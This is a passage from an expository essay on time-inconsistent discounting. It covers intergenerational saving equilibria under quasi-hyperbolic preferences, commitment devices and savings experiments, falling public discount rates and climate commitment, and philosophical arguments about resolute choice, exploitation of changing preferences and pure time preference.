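This share is the same for every generation and does not depend on wealth, so the assumption that later generations save a fixed share holds, and the rule is an equilibrium. This equilibrium is consistent planning with a generation in place of each self. According to Barro, Phelps and Pollak found their equilibrium through a similar conjecture. *Equilibrium Welfare and Government Policy with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith, 2001) gives the same formula for a consumer who faces a constant return.

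With δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the weights on later generations add up to 4.5. Each generation saves 4.5/5.5, or 0.818, of its wealth and consumes the remaining 0.182. If R = 1.2, each generation inherits 1.2 × 0.818 = 0.982 of the previous generation's wealth, so wealth shrinks by 1.8 percent a generation. After 50 generations, about 40 percent of the original wealth is left.

The share saved does not depend on the return, R, a result specific to logarithmic utility, but the return does determine whether the family grows richer or poorer. At a saving share of 0.818, wealth grows only if R is above 1.222.

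The model has no final generation, but its result is close to that of a model with a long but finite line of generations. In the finite case, the last generation would save nothing. The one before it would save a share of 0.310, a generation with ten successors 0.746, and a generation with fifty successors 0.817. Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, proves that a finite version of the game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, and that the saving shares converge as the horizon lengthens.

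Here too, an outsider who saw only the imperfectly altruistic family's accounts could not discover that no generation approves of what the later ones do. A perfectly altruistic family, in which every generation does approve, saves the share δ if utility is logarithmic, so one with δ = 0.818 would have identical accounts. Krusell and colleagues prove this equivalence for their model, and Barro proves a continuous-time version.

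### What a generation would dictate

If one generation could fix the saving of all its successors as well as its own, it would have each of them save the share δ, here 0.9, because it discounts among later generations by δ per step, with no extra penalty. It would itself save 0.818, as before. It still weighs ln(1 − s) against 4.5 · ln s, because with logarithmic utility a given percentage increase in the inheritance is worth the same to it whatever share its heirs save.

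Under the founder's plan, wealth grows by 8 percent a generation (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08) from the second generation on, and after 50 generations the family has about 43 times its original fortune. For any R between 1.111 and 1.222, the founder wants the family to grow richer after the first bequest, but in equilibrium it grows poorer.

No generation has a special right to dictate how much the others save, though. If the founder's parents had held the same power, they would have made the founder save 0.9 too. Barro similarly remarks that if people could bind the future forever, someone would probably have done so long ago, and everyone alive now would be living under the patient part of an ancestor's plan.

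### Other utility functions

When utility is not logarithmic, a generation has to consider what its heirs will do with a larger inheritance. The heirs will consume part of any extra unit and save the rest, and the present generation values the two parts differently.

It gives the part that its children consume the weight βδ. The part that they save goes to the grandchildren and beyond, and there the present generation's weights are βδ², βδ³ and so on, which are δ times the weights that the children themselves apply. The children save up to the point where, by their own weights, a unit saved is worth as much as a unit consumed. By the parents' weights, a unit saved is therefore worth δ times the children's marginal utility, while a unit consumed is worth only βδ times it. If everyone saves the share s, the parents in effect discount by the factor

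δ · [β(1 − s) + s].

With utility of the form c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where θ again measures how quickly marginal utility falls, the equilibrium share satisfies

s^θ = δ · R^(1−θ) · [β + (1 − β)s].

This is Laibson's equation rewritten in terms of the share saved. It reduces to the earlier formula when θ = 1. The solutions below still use β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and R = 1.2.

| θ | Share saved in equilibrium | Share a dictating generation saves itself | Share it imposes on later generations | Change in wealth per generation in equilibrium |
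|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.713 | 0.897 | 0.972 | −14.4% |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.900 | −1.8% |
| 2 | 0.828 | 0.820 | 0.866 | −0.6% |
| 3 | 0.830 | 0.824 | 0.855 | −0.4% |

In these examples the disagreement matters most when θ is low. Generations then mind unequal consumption less, so a patient planner would make the early ones consume very little to earn the return on saving, while the actual early generations consume more. At θ = 3 no generation wants consumption to differ much across generations, and the equilibrium share is within three percentage points of the imposed one. A founder who can dictate later choices makes the same first choice as a naive founder who wrongly expects later generations to obey. The gap between the founder's own share and the equilibrium share therefore changes sign at θ = 1, as in Groneck and colleagues' result.

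Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, revived the model for the debate about climate policy. He assumed that each generation accepts a duty to treat everyone equally but doesn't feel bound to sacrifice itself completely to that duty. In the notation used here, δ = 1 and β < 1. The model appealed to him because strict equality requires enormous saving. In a simple growth model without discounting, a θ of 1.5 or less, the range of the estimates he cited, implies saving at least two thirds of income.

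The equation shows how much a little self-regard lowers the saving required of each generation. With δ = 1, θ = 1.5 and R = 1.2, and with income defined as the return on inherited capital, perfect altruism requires each generation to save 65 percent of its income. With β = 0.5, each generation saves 48 percent in equilibrium. It then behaves as if it discounted exponentially by a factor of 0.957 per generation, although it would like all later generations to count equally. Arrow concluded that a game of this sort can produce ordinary discounting from preferences that do not discount between future people.

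### Why every generation would prefer a higher common rate

Phelps and Pollak also found that every generation would be better off, judged by its own altruistic preferences, if all of them saved a little more than they do in equilibrium. Laibson asked how much more, and one line of algebra gives the answer for logarithmic utility.

Suppose a generation could choose a single saving share for itself and all its successors. When it alone saves more, each later generation's wealth rises once. When everybody saves more, the tenth successor's wealth rises ten times over, because it has passed through ten rounds of saving. The weight on ln s is therefore no longer 0.45 + 0.405 + 0.3645 + …, which is 4.5, but 0.45 × 1 + 0.405 × 2 + 0.3645 × 3 + …, which is 45. Everybody also consumes a smaller share, so the weight on ln(1 − s) rises from 1 to 5.5. The value of a common share s is

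5.5 · ln(1 − s) + 45 · ln s,

plus terms that do not depend on s. It is highest at 45/50.5, or 0.891. In general the preferred common share is βδ / (βδ + (1 − δ)(1 − δ + βδ)).

Every generation solves the same problem and so chooses the same common saving rate, provided that the rate also binds the generation choosing it. Later generations gain in two ways, since they prefer the common rate and also inherit more than they would have in equilibrium. The rate does not have to be exact, because the first generation prefers any common rate between 0.818 and about 0.943 to the equilibrium.

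Here is what happens to a family that starts with 100 units of wealth:

| | Equilibrium | Common share of 0.891 | First generation dictates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption of the 1st generation | 18.2 | 10.9 | 18.2 |
| Consumption of the 2nd generation | 17.9 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| Consumption of the 11th generation | 15.1 | 21.3 | 19.6 |
| Wealth after 50 generations | 40 | about 2,850 | about 4,260 |

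The first generation likes the move from the equilibrium to the common share as much as it would like a 20 percent larger fortune with the equilibrium left in place. Dictating would be worth 24 percent, so most of what the founder could get by ruling its descendants is available from a rule that applies to everybody. (A later section asks who gains when one generation binds the rest.)

No generation gains by raising its saving rate alone. If the founder saves 0.891 and expects its heirs to keep saving 0.818, it gives up consumption for descendants who will pass on less than it wants, and it is worse off by its own weights. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that arises in consistent planning, but here the players are successive generations, most of whom never meet.

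### Is the equilibrium really inefficient?

John Lane and Tapan Mitra challenged the claim of inefficiency in 1981. Whether the claim holds depends on what we count as a gain, how far into the future each generation cares about, and which alternatives we treat as available.

In the table, moving to the common share cuts the first generation's consumption by 40 percent. Consumption is lower for the first six generations, about the same for the seventh and higher after that. The early generations gain only because they care about the later ones. If we measured each generation's welfare by its own consumption, the early generations would lose, and the equilibrium would be efficient, because the family wastes nothing and one generation can consume more only if another consumes less. The claim that the equilibrium is inefficient therefore depends on counting altruistic preferences as part of welfare,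 as economists usually do.

It also matters that parents care about generations after their children. Suppose each generation gives its children's consumption a weight of 0.45 and gives no weight to anyone later. In equilibrium, each saves 0.310 of its wealth. A higher common share would make the first generation worse off, because it would force the children to save for grandchildren the first generation doesn't care about. The first generation would prefer a lower common share, 0.237, but that would leave distant descendants poorer. So no common share would make every generation better off than in equilibrium.

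Even this family could do better with a more specific agreement. Starting from 100 units and R = 1.2, the first generation consumes 69.0 and its children consume 25.7. Saving one more unit would lower the parents' utility by 1/69.0, or 0.0145. If the children consumed all 1.2 units of the proceeds, the parents would gain 0.45 × 1.2/25.7, or 0.0210. Both generations would be better off, and the grandchildren would be no worse off. Without such an agreement, the children would pass on 31 percent of the extra, which would reduce the parents' gain to 0.0145, equal to their loss from saving it. The equilibrium is therefore inefficient if any division of the family's wealth is allowed, but not if all generations must save at the same rate.

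If the sequence of generations never ends, they might enforce the better arrangement themselves. Suppose, in the original model, that each generation saves 0.891 as long as all its predecessors did, and that after any lapse, all later generations save 0.818. A generation that lapses can then do no better than the old equilibrium. It prefers the common rate of 0.891, so it complies. This too is a subgame perfect equilibrium, and Laibson notes that the infinite game has a continuum of equilibria.

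I would not put much weight on it in practice, and most of the economists discussed here don't. Barro points out that such threats fail if the line of generations has a known end. The threat is also hard to believe. After a lapse, the next generation would prefer to forgive it and start again at 0.891, and a generation that expects forgiveness will lapse. This renegotiation problem led Asheim to require more than subgame perfection. Krusell and colleagues exclude equilibria of this kind and consider only those that a finite line of generations would approach as it gets longer.

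Handing the decision to a government that has the same preferences and cannot bind its successors does not help either. Krusell and colleagues study an economy in which the return falls as capital accumulates, and find that such a planner leaves people strictly worse off than the market does whenever β differs from 1. With β below 1, people save partly to induce the next generation to save. A private saver takes the return as given and expects an extra unit of saving to induce a good deal more. The planner sees that the extra capital will depress the return, so it expects less further saving and saves less itself. With logarithmic utility, capital that lasts one period, a capital share of 36 percent of output, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, private savers save 29 percent of output and the planner saves 19 percent. Each generation would like its successors to save 32 percent.

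### From generations to selves

For almost thirty years, economists used this discount function mainly in the theory of saving between generations. In one exception, according to Laibson, George Akerlof in 1991 analysed decision-makers who put a special premium on present effort, which amounts to the case δ = 1, but who did not foresee that they would change their minds.

In papers of 1996 and 1997, Laibson applied the formula to one consumer's successive selves instead of a dynasty. He also gave the game a last period, which removes the multiple equilibria. He used β, which in 1968 had represented limited concern for one's descendants, to mimic the steep initial drop of a hyperbolic discount function.

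The algebra is the same when one person's successive selves replace the generations, and the result about common saving rates still holds. Laibson set β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 per year, θ = 3 and an interest rate of 4 percent. His consumer saves 13.3 percent of income in equilibrium but would choose 24.1 percent as a permanent rate for all selves, including the present one, and all of them would be better off at that rate. Laibson compared the gap of about 11 percentage points with a survey by the economist Douglas Bernheim, in which American baby boomers reported saving a median of 10 points less than they thought they should. Laibson chose β to produce this match, so it is not independent evidence for the model, although he adds that 0.6 is consistent with experiments on one-year discount rates.

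Those experiments can't justify using the same β for generations, because they concern how people treat their own near future. A parent who can't resist spending this month's pay may still care steadily about grandchildren. Nor can a β estimated across generations be applied to one person's spending, since limited concern for descendants isn't evidence of impatience before payday.

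## The view that the present self should bind its successors

Consistent planning assumes that later selves are free to choose for themselves. Strotz thought an agent should bind them instead if it can. He held that an agent will always prefer precommitment when nothing is uncertain and some means of binding exists.

Strotz applied the same standard of rationality to today's choice and tomorrow's. Tomorrow it will be rational to drop today's plan, because tomorrow's weights will favour another. But it is also rational today to secure what today's weights favour, including what happens tomorrow. The later self will probably regret having been bound, but in Strotz's view this doesn't count against binding, because binding would have no purpose if no later self ever wanted to break free.

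An agent should even be willing to pay to bind its later selves. To the first self of the hyperbolic agent with 110 units and three days to live, making the second self consume 30 units as planned, instead of 33.3, is worth about half a unit. Over a lifetime of such conflicts, binding can be worth much more. Laibson calculated that his consumer with β = 0.6 would give up nine-tenths of a year's income for a permanent scheme that enforced more patient saving. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used.

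Precommitment can support spending as well as saving. Someone who borrows for a holiday binds their later selves to pay for it, and the loan is possible because those later selves cannot default.

### How binding works

Laibson compared illiquid assets to the goose that laid golden eggs, because they pay off over many years and lose value if the owner tries to cash them in at once. He noted that over two thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets held by American households at the end of 1994 was illiquid, including pensions, houses and land. These holdings are weak evidence of a wish for commitment, since people also buy houses to live in and pensions for the tax relief.

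In Laibson's model, a consumer can hold a liquid asset and an illiquid one that pays the same return. The only difference is that the consumer must request money from the illiquid asset one period before receiving it. This delay is enough to protect the savings, because a quasi-hyperbolic self is especially impatient only about the current period, and if it sells the illiquid asset, the next self gets the money.

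The illiquid asset protects past savings but cannot make a later self save out of its wages. The consumer would need a contract with someone who could collect a fine whenever the consumer failed to save. Laibson points out that American courts generally award compensation for losses and refuse to enforce penalties meant as a deterrent. The other party loses nothing when the consumer fails to save, so a court would have no loss to compensate. The later self could also pay the other party to cancel the contract, and both would gain.

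Other people can also undo a commitment. A consumer might give all their wealth to one bank in return for fixed yearly payments, then borrow against those payments from another bank. Laibson suggests that easier borrowing of this kind may have contributed to the fall in American saving.

An irrevocable trust is harder to undo, because the maker transfers property to trustees on fixed terms and gives up the right to take it back. In Strotz's family of brothers, the eldest could use a trust to provide for his favourites after his death. Without one, he might give them extra now, since he knows the next brother will favour others. Strotz asked whose wishes should count if the maker later tries to revoke the trust, and did not think the question had a clear answer.

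A legislature can bind later legislatures by writing a rule into a constitution that only a large majority can amend. Such a rule makes policy harder to change but not impossible, so it is more like a savings account that charges a penalty for early withdrawal than one that forbids it.

A penalty of the right size can produce the patient plan exactly. Suppose a self must forfeit a share p of anything it withdraws early. Each unit withdrawn gives it 1 − p units to consume now, while its present bias multiplies the value of leaving the unit saved by β. If 1 − p = β, the penalty and the bias reduce the two values by the same proportion, so the bias no longer affects the choice. For β = 0.6, the penalty is 40 percent. Laibson showed that a government could instead combine a 10 percent penalty with a subsidy that raises the interest rate by 1.5 percentage points. He estimated that American retirement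 accounts, which had a 10 percent penalty, gave savers a tax advantage worth about 1.75 points.

### An experiment on the demand for commitment

An exponential discounter has no reason to accept restrictions on an account that pays no extra interest. A naive agent sees no reason to either, because it expects its later selves to follow its plan. If people choose such accounts, some of them probably foresee problems with their self-control.

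Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2015), in *Self Control and Commitment*, tested this by asking participants to divide money between a liquid account and a commitment account whose withdrawal restrictions varied randomly across participants. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2012) described a year-long design in which both accounts paid 22 percent interest. Participants could withdraw from the liquid account at any time, but the commitment account restricted withdrawals until a goal date they chose. One version charged 10 percent for early withdrawals, and the strictest allowed none.

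*Self-control and liquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2016) reports that participants put about half their money into commitment accounts, on average across seven types of contract. When the commitment account paid the same interest as the unrestricted account, the strictest version attracted the most money. This is hard to explain as confusion or a habit of splitting money evenly, because neither would make people favour the strictest terms.

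Beshears and colleagues found that stricter terms no longer attracted more money when the commitment account paid more interest than the liquid one. They infer that the sample also included people who had no present bias or did not know they had it. Such people would choose the commitment account for its interest and prefer fewer restrictions, which could offset the demand from those who wanted to be bound. The experiment therefore shows that some people, though not necessarily most, want commitment. An interest rate of 22 percent also gave everyone an unusually good reason to leave the money alone.

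### The value of keeping options open

Strotz thought the puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often. He answered that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. Commitment removes options, which people will pay to keep open for the same reason that they buy insurance.

Suppose an agent has savings that will be worth 10 units of utility in old age. Next year's self could spend them instead, for 6 units in an ordinary year or 30 in an emergency. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Today's self discounts both dates equally, so it wants to keep the savings in an ordinary year and spend them in an emergency. Next year's self will value keeping the savings at only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it will spend them either way.

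Locking the savings away gains 4 units in an ordinary year and loses 20 in an emergency, so the lock is worthwhile only if the chance of an emergency is below one in six. The table gives the expected value of each arrangement to today's self, on the assumption that a 20 percent penalty reduces the benefit of spending by 20 percent. It omits the factor β, which applies equally to all the arrangements.

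| Chance of an emergency | No restriction | Complete lock | 20 percent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8.4 | 10 | 11.4 |
| 1 in 4 | 12 | 10 | 13.5 |

If the chance of an emergency is one in four, the agent would rather trust its biased successor than lock the savings away. The penalty is better than either option, because it reduces the temptation from 6 to 4.8, just below 5, and still leaves 24 for an emergency. But it would fail against a temptation worth 7, which it would reduce only to 5.6. The penalty must be 50 percent, or 1 − β, to stop every withdrawal that today's self would oppose and no others.

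Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Illiquidity*, credit Amador, Werning and Angeletos with analysing this trade-off in 2006. In a 2023 version of the paper, Beshears and colleagues ask how a government should design retirement accounts for people whose needs vary unpredictably and who do not recognise their own present bias. The government returns the penalties it collects to the population. If everyone has the same β, a single account with an early-withdrawal penalty of 1 − β comes close to the best system. If β varies from person to person, no single penalty suits everyone, and a system of two accounts, one of them completely liquid, comes close to the best.

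### Public discount rates that fall with delay

Some governments discount distant benefits at a lower rate than near ones. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (February 2026) sets the rate British officials use for most costs and benefits at 3.5 percent a year for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75, and 2.5 percent for years 76 to 125. Britain introduced falling rates in 2003, and many other governments followed.

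Officials count the years from the start of each appraisal, so a later appraisal can reverse an earlier decision. Consider a plan to spend 38 million pounds in year 30 for a benefit of 100 million in year 60. The Treasury's discount factors for those years are 0.3563 and 0.1468. Discounted to today, the cost is 13.5 million and the benefit is 14.7 million, so the plan passes. If officials restart the schedule in year 30, the cost is 38 million and the benefit, now 30 years away, is worth 35.6 million, so the plan fails even though none of the forecasts has changed. If officials appraised the plan every year, it would first fail in year 17.

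The government could prevent this by anchoring the schedule to calendar dates. An official in year 30 would then apply the 3 percent rate that today's schedule assigns to the following 30 years and approve the spending.

Whether the government should bind its successors depends on why its discount rate falls with delay. HM Treasury's reason is uncertainty about the numbers behind the rate, such as future economic growth. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent forever, depending on growth. Averaging the two discount factors gives a rate of about 3 percent for the first year but only 1.1 percent for the hundredth, because at long delays almost all the remaining weight comes from the low-rate case. After 30 years, officials will have a much better idea of which rate is right. If they then reject a project because growth has been fast, they are responding to new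 information, which is consistent with the original reasoning. They would be inconsistent if they restarted the original schedule regardless of how fast the economy had grown.

However, growth cannot explain the whole pattern. HM Treasury's separate rate for health benefits excludes expected growth, and it also falls, from 1.5 percent to about 1.07 percent.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), commissioned by HM Treasury, recommends rates of 3 percent, 2.5 percent and 2.25 percent over the same three periods, with a single schedule for health and everything else. The Treasury later said it would cut the main rate to 3 percent and publish full details with the budget on October 28, according to a news report on WDEZ. The recommended schedule could still produce reversals. A project that costs between 41.2 and 47.7 million in year 30 and brings a benefit of 100 million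 in year 60 would pass if appraised today but fail if appraised in year 30.

Freeman and Groom also want the government to review the rates at least every five years, and sooner if growth forecasts change markedly. A government that did so could respond to new evidence, but it could not promise that its successors would use today's schedule.

### Binding future climate policy

Climate policy is a natural case for commitment because carbon dioxide emitted today will affect people for centuries. In *Carbon taxes and climate commitment with non-constant time preference*, Iverson and Karp (2017) estimated how much a government would gain by binding its successors. In their model, a new planner takes over every decade and sets the world's carbon emissions for that decade, while households decide how much to save.

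Everyone uses the same delay-based discount function, a weighted average of two exponentials. One falls by 3 percent a year and has a weight of 80 percent, and the other falls by 0.1 percent a year and has a weight of 20 percent. The discount rate starts at about 2.4 percent and falls to about 0.6 percent after a century. Iverson and Karp call this discounting hyperbolic because the rate falls with delay, although the curve is not a hyperbola.

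Without commitment, both planners and households practise consistent planning. Iverson and Karp then let the first planner fix emissions for a chosen number of decades. Later planners cannot break this commitment while it lasts, but households remain free to make their own decisions. Once it ends, each planner again controls only its own decade.

In the simplest version, with logarithmic utility, commitment does not change the first decade's carbon tax, but the planners disagree more about decades further ahead. With Iverson and Karp's formula and parameters, the first planner wants the tax 30 years later, as a share of world output, to be about 1.6 times what the planner of that decade would choose, and the tax a century later to be about three times as high. Without commitment, emissions stay at about a third of their level when Iverson and Karp wrote. With permanent commitment, they start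 there too but eventually fall by another two thirds.

Permanent commitment would be worth about 16 trillion dollars to the first generation, or 2.3 percent of world output over its decade. A climate policy without commitment is worth 13.3 percent. A commitment of a few decades is worth almost nothing, and it must last 160 years to be worth 1 percent of output. Planners close together in time want similar policies, so a short commitment changes little. A longer one resolves larger disagreements, but the first generation gives less weight to the benefits because they come later.

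The results are similar when climate damage rises more steeply with the amount of carbon in the air, but later planners then respond more strongly to what their predecessors do. When a century of strict policy ends, the next planners inherit air with less carbon and set a lower tax than they would have without the commitment. The first planner expects this and therefore values the commitment less.

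Iverson and Karp conclude that looking for a way to bind future climate policy is probably futile. Short commitments are hardly worth having, and long ones would have to survive many governments with growing reasons to break them. Their model may even overstate the case for binding, because it contains no uncertainty. A government that fixed emissions for 160 years would also give up the chance to respond to cheaper clean energy or to better estimates of the damage. These figures measure the gain to the generation that does the binding. (A later section considers the generations that are bound.)

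### Resolute choice

An agent that could keep to its plans would not need locks or penalties. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this possibility, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent carries out a plan because it adopted that plan earlier, even if it would otherwise have come to prefer something else. McClennen argued that such an agent can do better than a sophisticated one, which either spends resources on precommitment or gives up plans that its later selves would abandon.

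In Lattimore and Hutter's numerical game, the first self takes the safe reward because it knows the second self would not wait. If the second self were resolute, the first self could continue. Both would gain, since the second self would get an outcome it values at 6 instead of 0. Neither would have to spend resources on a binding device.

The difficulty comes when the second self has to act. The first self has already continued, and the second self cannot change that. The second self can get 6 by waiting or 9 by taking the quick reward. Strotz held that following an old plan just because it was once the best is "not rational if that plan is not the optimal one at the present date".

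A defender of McClennen can reply that the second self has a choice between 6 and 9 only because the first self trusted it to wait. An agent known for taking the quick reward would have ended up with 0. This is a good reason to want to be resolute, or at least to be thought so. But it doesn't give the second self a reason to wait once it has been trusted, because taking the quick reward still gives it 9.

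The second self would have a reason to wait if a single lapse would make later selves stop trusting one another. Waiting would then serve its own preferences, as in the savings equilibrium where each generation complies because it fears the consequences of a lapse. But that is consistent planning, and it depends on a threat that later selves may not carry out. The second self would also have a reason to wait if it cared about keeping its plans for their own sake. Its preferences would then differ from those in the example, and the agent would have solved the problem by changing what it wants (a later section discusses agents that can rewrite their own discounting).

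McClennen's argument is weaker when the later self gains nothing from the plan. The hyperbolic agent that planned to wait for 110 dollars would rather take 100 dollars when day 30 comes. It could take the 100 dollars even if it had never resolved to wait, so the day-30 self has not benefited from being trusted to keep the plan. The argument is weaker still between generations, because the heirs never adopted the founder's plan and have no resolution of their own to keep.

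## The view that an agent should discount at a constant rate or not at all

An agent that binds its later selves, or plans around them, still disagrees with them. Many economists and philosophers think this disagreement is itself the problem, and that the agent should remove it by changing how it discounts. Economists usually require only that the rate be constant, however high it is. A long line of philosophers has held that the only defensible rate is zero.

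### A trader who profits from reversals

The usual argument for a constant rate is that a trader can exploit anyone who lacks one. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, illustrates this with Alice, an agent who applies the same discounts for delay every day. To her, a unit of well-being three days away is worth 0.8 of a unit two days away, but a unit two days away is worth only 0.2 of a unit one day away. On Monday she expects 60 units on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. A trader then makes her two offers.

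| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade (20 Wednesday units for 30 Thursday units) | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade (40 Thursday units for 10 Wednesday units) | 50 | 50 |

On Monday, the extra 30 Thursday units are worth 24 Wednesday units to her, so she gives up 20 Wednesday units for them. By Tuesday, 40 Thursday units are worth only 8 Wednesday units to her, so she trades them for 10. She has now lost 10 Wednesday units and 10 Thursday units to the trader.

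Ahmed proves that a trader can do this to any agent that applies the same delay-based weights every day, unless the weights fall at a constant rate. An exponential agent is safe because it always exchanges Wednesday's well-being for Thursday's at the same rate, so nobody can profit by buying from it one day and selling back the next.

The argument does not count against impatience itself. Suppose Alice discounted exponentially, with δ = 0.2 per day. She would refuse Monday's trade and accept Tuesday's, ending up with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. Her total of 90 is less than the 100 that the exploited Alice keeps. But the exponential Alice has gained on Wednesday, which she cares about far more than Thursday, so she has done well by her own standards.

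### What foresight changes

In a note, Ahmed adds that Alice would accept both trades even if she foresaw them. That is true only if she will get Tuesday's offer whatever she does on Monday.

Suppose instead that the trader will make Tuesday's offer only if Alice accepts Monday's. If she is sophisticated, she knows that accepting will lead to 50 and 50 instead of 60 and 60, so she refuses and the trader gets nothing.

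If Tuesday's offer is coming anyway, refusing Monday's trade leads to 70 and 20. By Monday's weights this is worth 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86 Wednesday units, while 50 and 50 is worth 90. Alice therefore accepts both trades, knowing the result. The trader has good reason to make Tuesday's offer whatever she does on Monday, because that trade is profitable by itself.

The trader could also charge her for staying away. If she expects Tuesday's offer to leave her with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday, worth 86 to her on Monday, she will pay 15 Wednesday units to prevent it. That leaves her with 45 and 60, worth 93. She now has less on Wednesday than she started with and no more on Thursday. Foresight therefore protects a sophisticated agent from some traps but not all, and an agent that pays for precommitment may be paying to guard against its own later choices.

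Whether this makes Alice irrational depends on whether we treat her as one decision-maker or several. If Monday's Alice and Tuesday's Alice were sisters who took turns managing a joint estate, the trader could profit from their disagreement in the same way. We would say that the sisters needed an agreement, not that either was irrational. Strotz similarly saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person who is in conflict with himself over time, so long as he takes the conflict into account when he plans.

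Callender adds practical doubts in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*. The trader has to know when Alice will change her mind and at what prices, and few of us ever meet such a trader. An agent with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24 does not discount exponentially, as one with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 does, but it could live a whole life without meeting an offer that exploits the difference. These points show that the weakness often does little harm, but they are less reassuring for an agent that will live for centuries and trade all the time.

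### The case against any pure time preference

It can be sensible to want money early because we can invest it, may expect to be richer later and so need it less, and may die before it arrives. Ahmed sets these reasons aside to isolate pure time preference, which means caring less about a later benefit even though it is certain to come and will be just as good when it does.

Many writers have thought it a mistake to discount the future merely because it is remote. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings next minute, if he could be equally sure of them. The economist William Stanley Jevons had already given a formula for spreading goods over time, which multiplies the marginal utility of goods at each date by its probability and by a discount for remoteness. Jevons thought a person of perfect good sense would keep the probability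 and drop the discount. Frank Ramsey blamed the discount for remoteness on a weak imagination.

These remarks rest on the thought that a date is only a position in time, and that a pain hurts as much whenever it occurs. Meghan Sullivan, who defends neutrality between times in *Time Biases* (2018), calls this the non-arbitrariness argument.

Derek Parfit agreed that position in time is no reason to care less, but he argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to care less about one's more distant future because psychological connectedness weakens over the years. Connectedness is the number of memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits that link a person now with the same person later, and Parfit held that it is part of what matters in survival.

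Ahmed shows that discounting of this kind will hardly ever be exponential. Suppose half of Alice's links to her future are memories, half of which fade each day, and the rest are character traits, a fifth of which fade each day. After one, two and three days she keeps 65, 44.5 and 31.9 percent of the links. She loses 35 percent of her links on the first day but only 28 percent of the remaining links on the third, because by then most of them are character traits. If Alice discounts in proportion to these links, her discount rate falls with delay and the trader can exploit her. Ahmed concludes that Parfit's argument supports only a form of discounting that is arguably irrational.

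But the more seriously we take Parfit's reason for discounting, the less the exploitation argument counts against it. If Alice on Thursday is partly a different person, then the choices made on Monday and Tuesday look more like dealings between the two sisters than like one person's mistake.

Some people deny that discounting the future needs a reason. Callender recalls that when Samuelson wrote, economists took preferences as given and judged only whether they were consistent with one another. On that view, people no more have to justify caring less about next year than they have to justify disliking coffee. Some also defend preference reversals, arguing that one person can want different things on two dates without being irrational, just as two people can. This position is hard to refute, but it is so permissive that under it, someone could rationally accept ten days of agony next year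 to avoid a slight ache this afternoon, knowing exactly how much each will hurt.

A discount rate of zero has its own problems. Arrow worried about the enormous saving it would require. Strotz pointed out that if a fixed stock has to last for infinitely many generations, giving them equal weight is meaningless as a guide, since any equal share above zero would eventually exhaust the stock. He also wrote that people who find all discounting foolish must have had very strong training as children, which changed their tastes as well as teaching them to plan consistently. That may explain their conviction, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

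### Does rationality require exponential discounting?

Callender constructs what he considers the best case for exponential discounting and then rejects it. The case starts from Halevy's result that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The threat of exploitation gives us a reason to be time-consistent. The non-arbitrariness argument gives us a reason to be time-invariant, because if a date is only a position, our preferences should look the same from every date. Time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, and a stationary agent that satisfies some standard axioms discounts exponentially.

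Callender objects to the demand for consistency because people change. If someone said they had bought a bright orange car because they would have preferred one ten years ago, we would find them strange rather than rational. The usual definition of consistency already allows for new information, so the objection matters only when a person's values change, as they probably will over a long life.

Callender argues against time invariance on the grounds that other things always change as time passes. We age, our capacity for particular pleasures changes and death gets closer, and all of these can be good reasons to discount. He doubts that asking what a rational person would prefer in a world without these changes tells us much about how to discount in this one.

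This objection would not trouble someone who thinks the right rate is zero. They can accept that ageing and risk are reasons to discount, but deny that time itself is a further reason. Preston Greene makes this reply to Callender in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, which defends zero rather than exponential discounting as the standard. Callender's own construction also supports a zero rate. If a difference in date is never a reason to care less, a difference in delay can hardly be one either, so an agent that accepted the non-arbitrariness argument would stop discounting instead of adopting a constant positive rate. Callender later derived stationarity directly from neutrality between times in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, although he contests that argument too.

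The case for a constant positive rate therefore rests mostly on the argument that agents whose discount rate varies can be exploited. This argument is reasonable for an agent that wants to act as one agent over time, but it gives no reason to want that. A constant rate also doesn't guarantee that we will approve of our past choices. Callender describes an exponential discounter who spends a fortune in one wild weekend and regrets it on Monday, because we tend to care little about pleasures that are over.

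### Teaching people a constant rate

Strotz was more interested in how people come to have a constant discount rate than in whether rationality requires one. He suspected that upbringing teaches most of us to replace our inborn discount function with a constant rate. In some people the training changes what they want, and they feel no further conflict. Others learn only to behave as if they had a constant rate. They keep their original discount function and sometimes act on it by splurging or bingeing.

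Teaching people to discount at a constant rate requires choosing the rate. Strotz's rule for consistent planning used the rate at which the true discount function falls at delay zero, but he asked why that should be the right one. The rule also rested on the error that Pollak corrected. Strotz suggested instead trusting people's judgment about their own future, so long as the dates are not close. He would let a person decide today how much to save over the rest of their life, with the plan starting a couple of years from now.

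For a quasi-hyperbolic agent, this means dropping the penalty β and keeping δ. The proposal is attractive because all the agent's selves agree about how to weigh two distant dates. But each self also wants an exception for its own present. Strotz's approach overrides that preference, and the mathematics of discounting doesn't show that the preference about distant dates is the correct one.

### Hyperbolic discounting from an unknown risk

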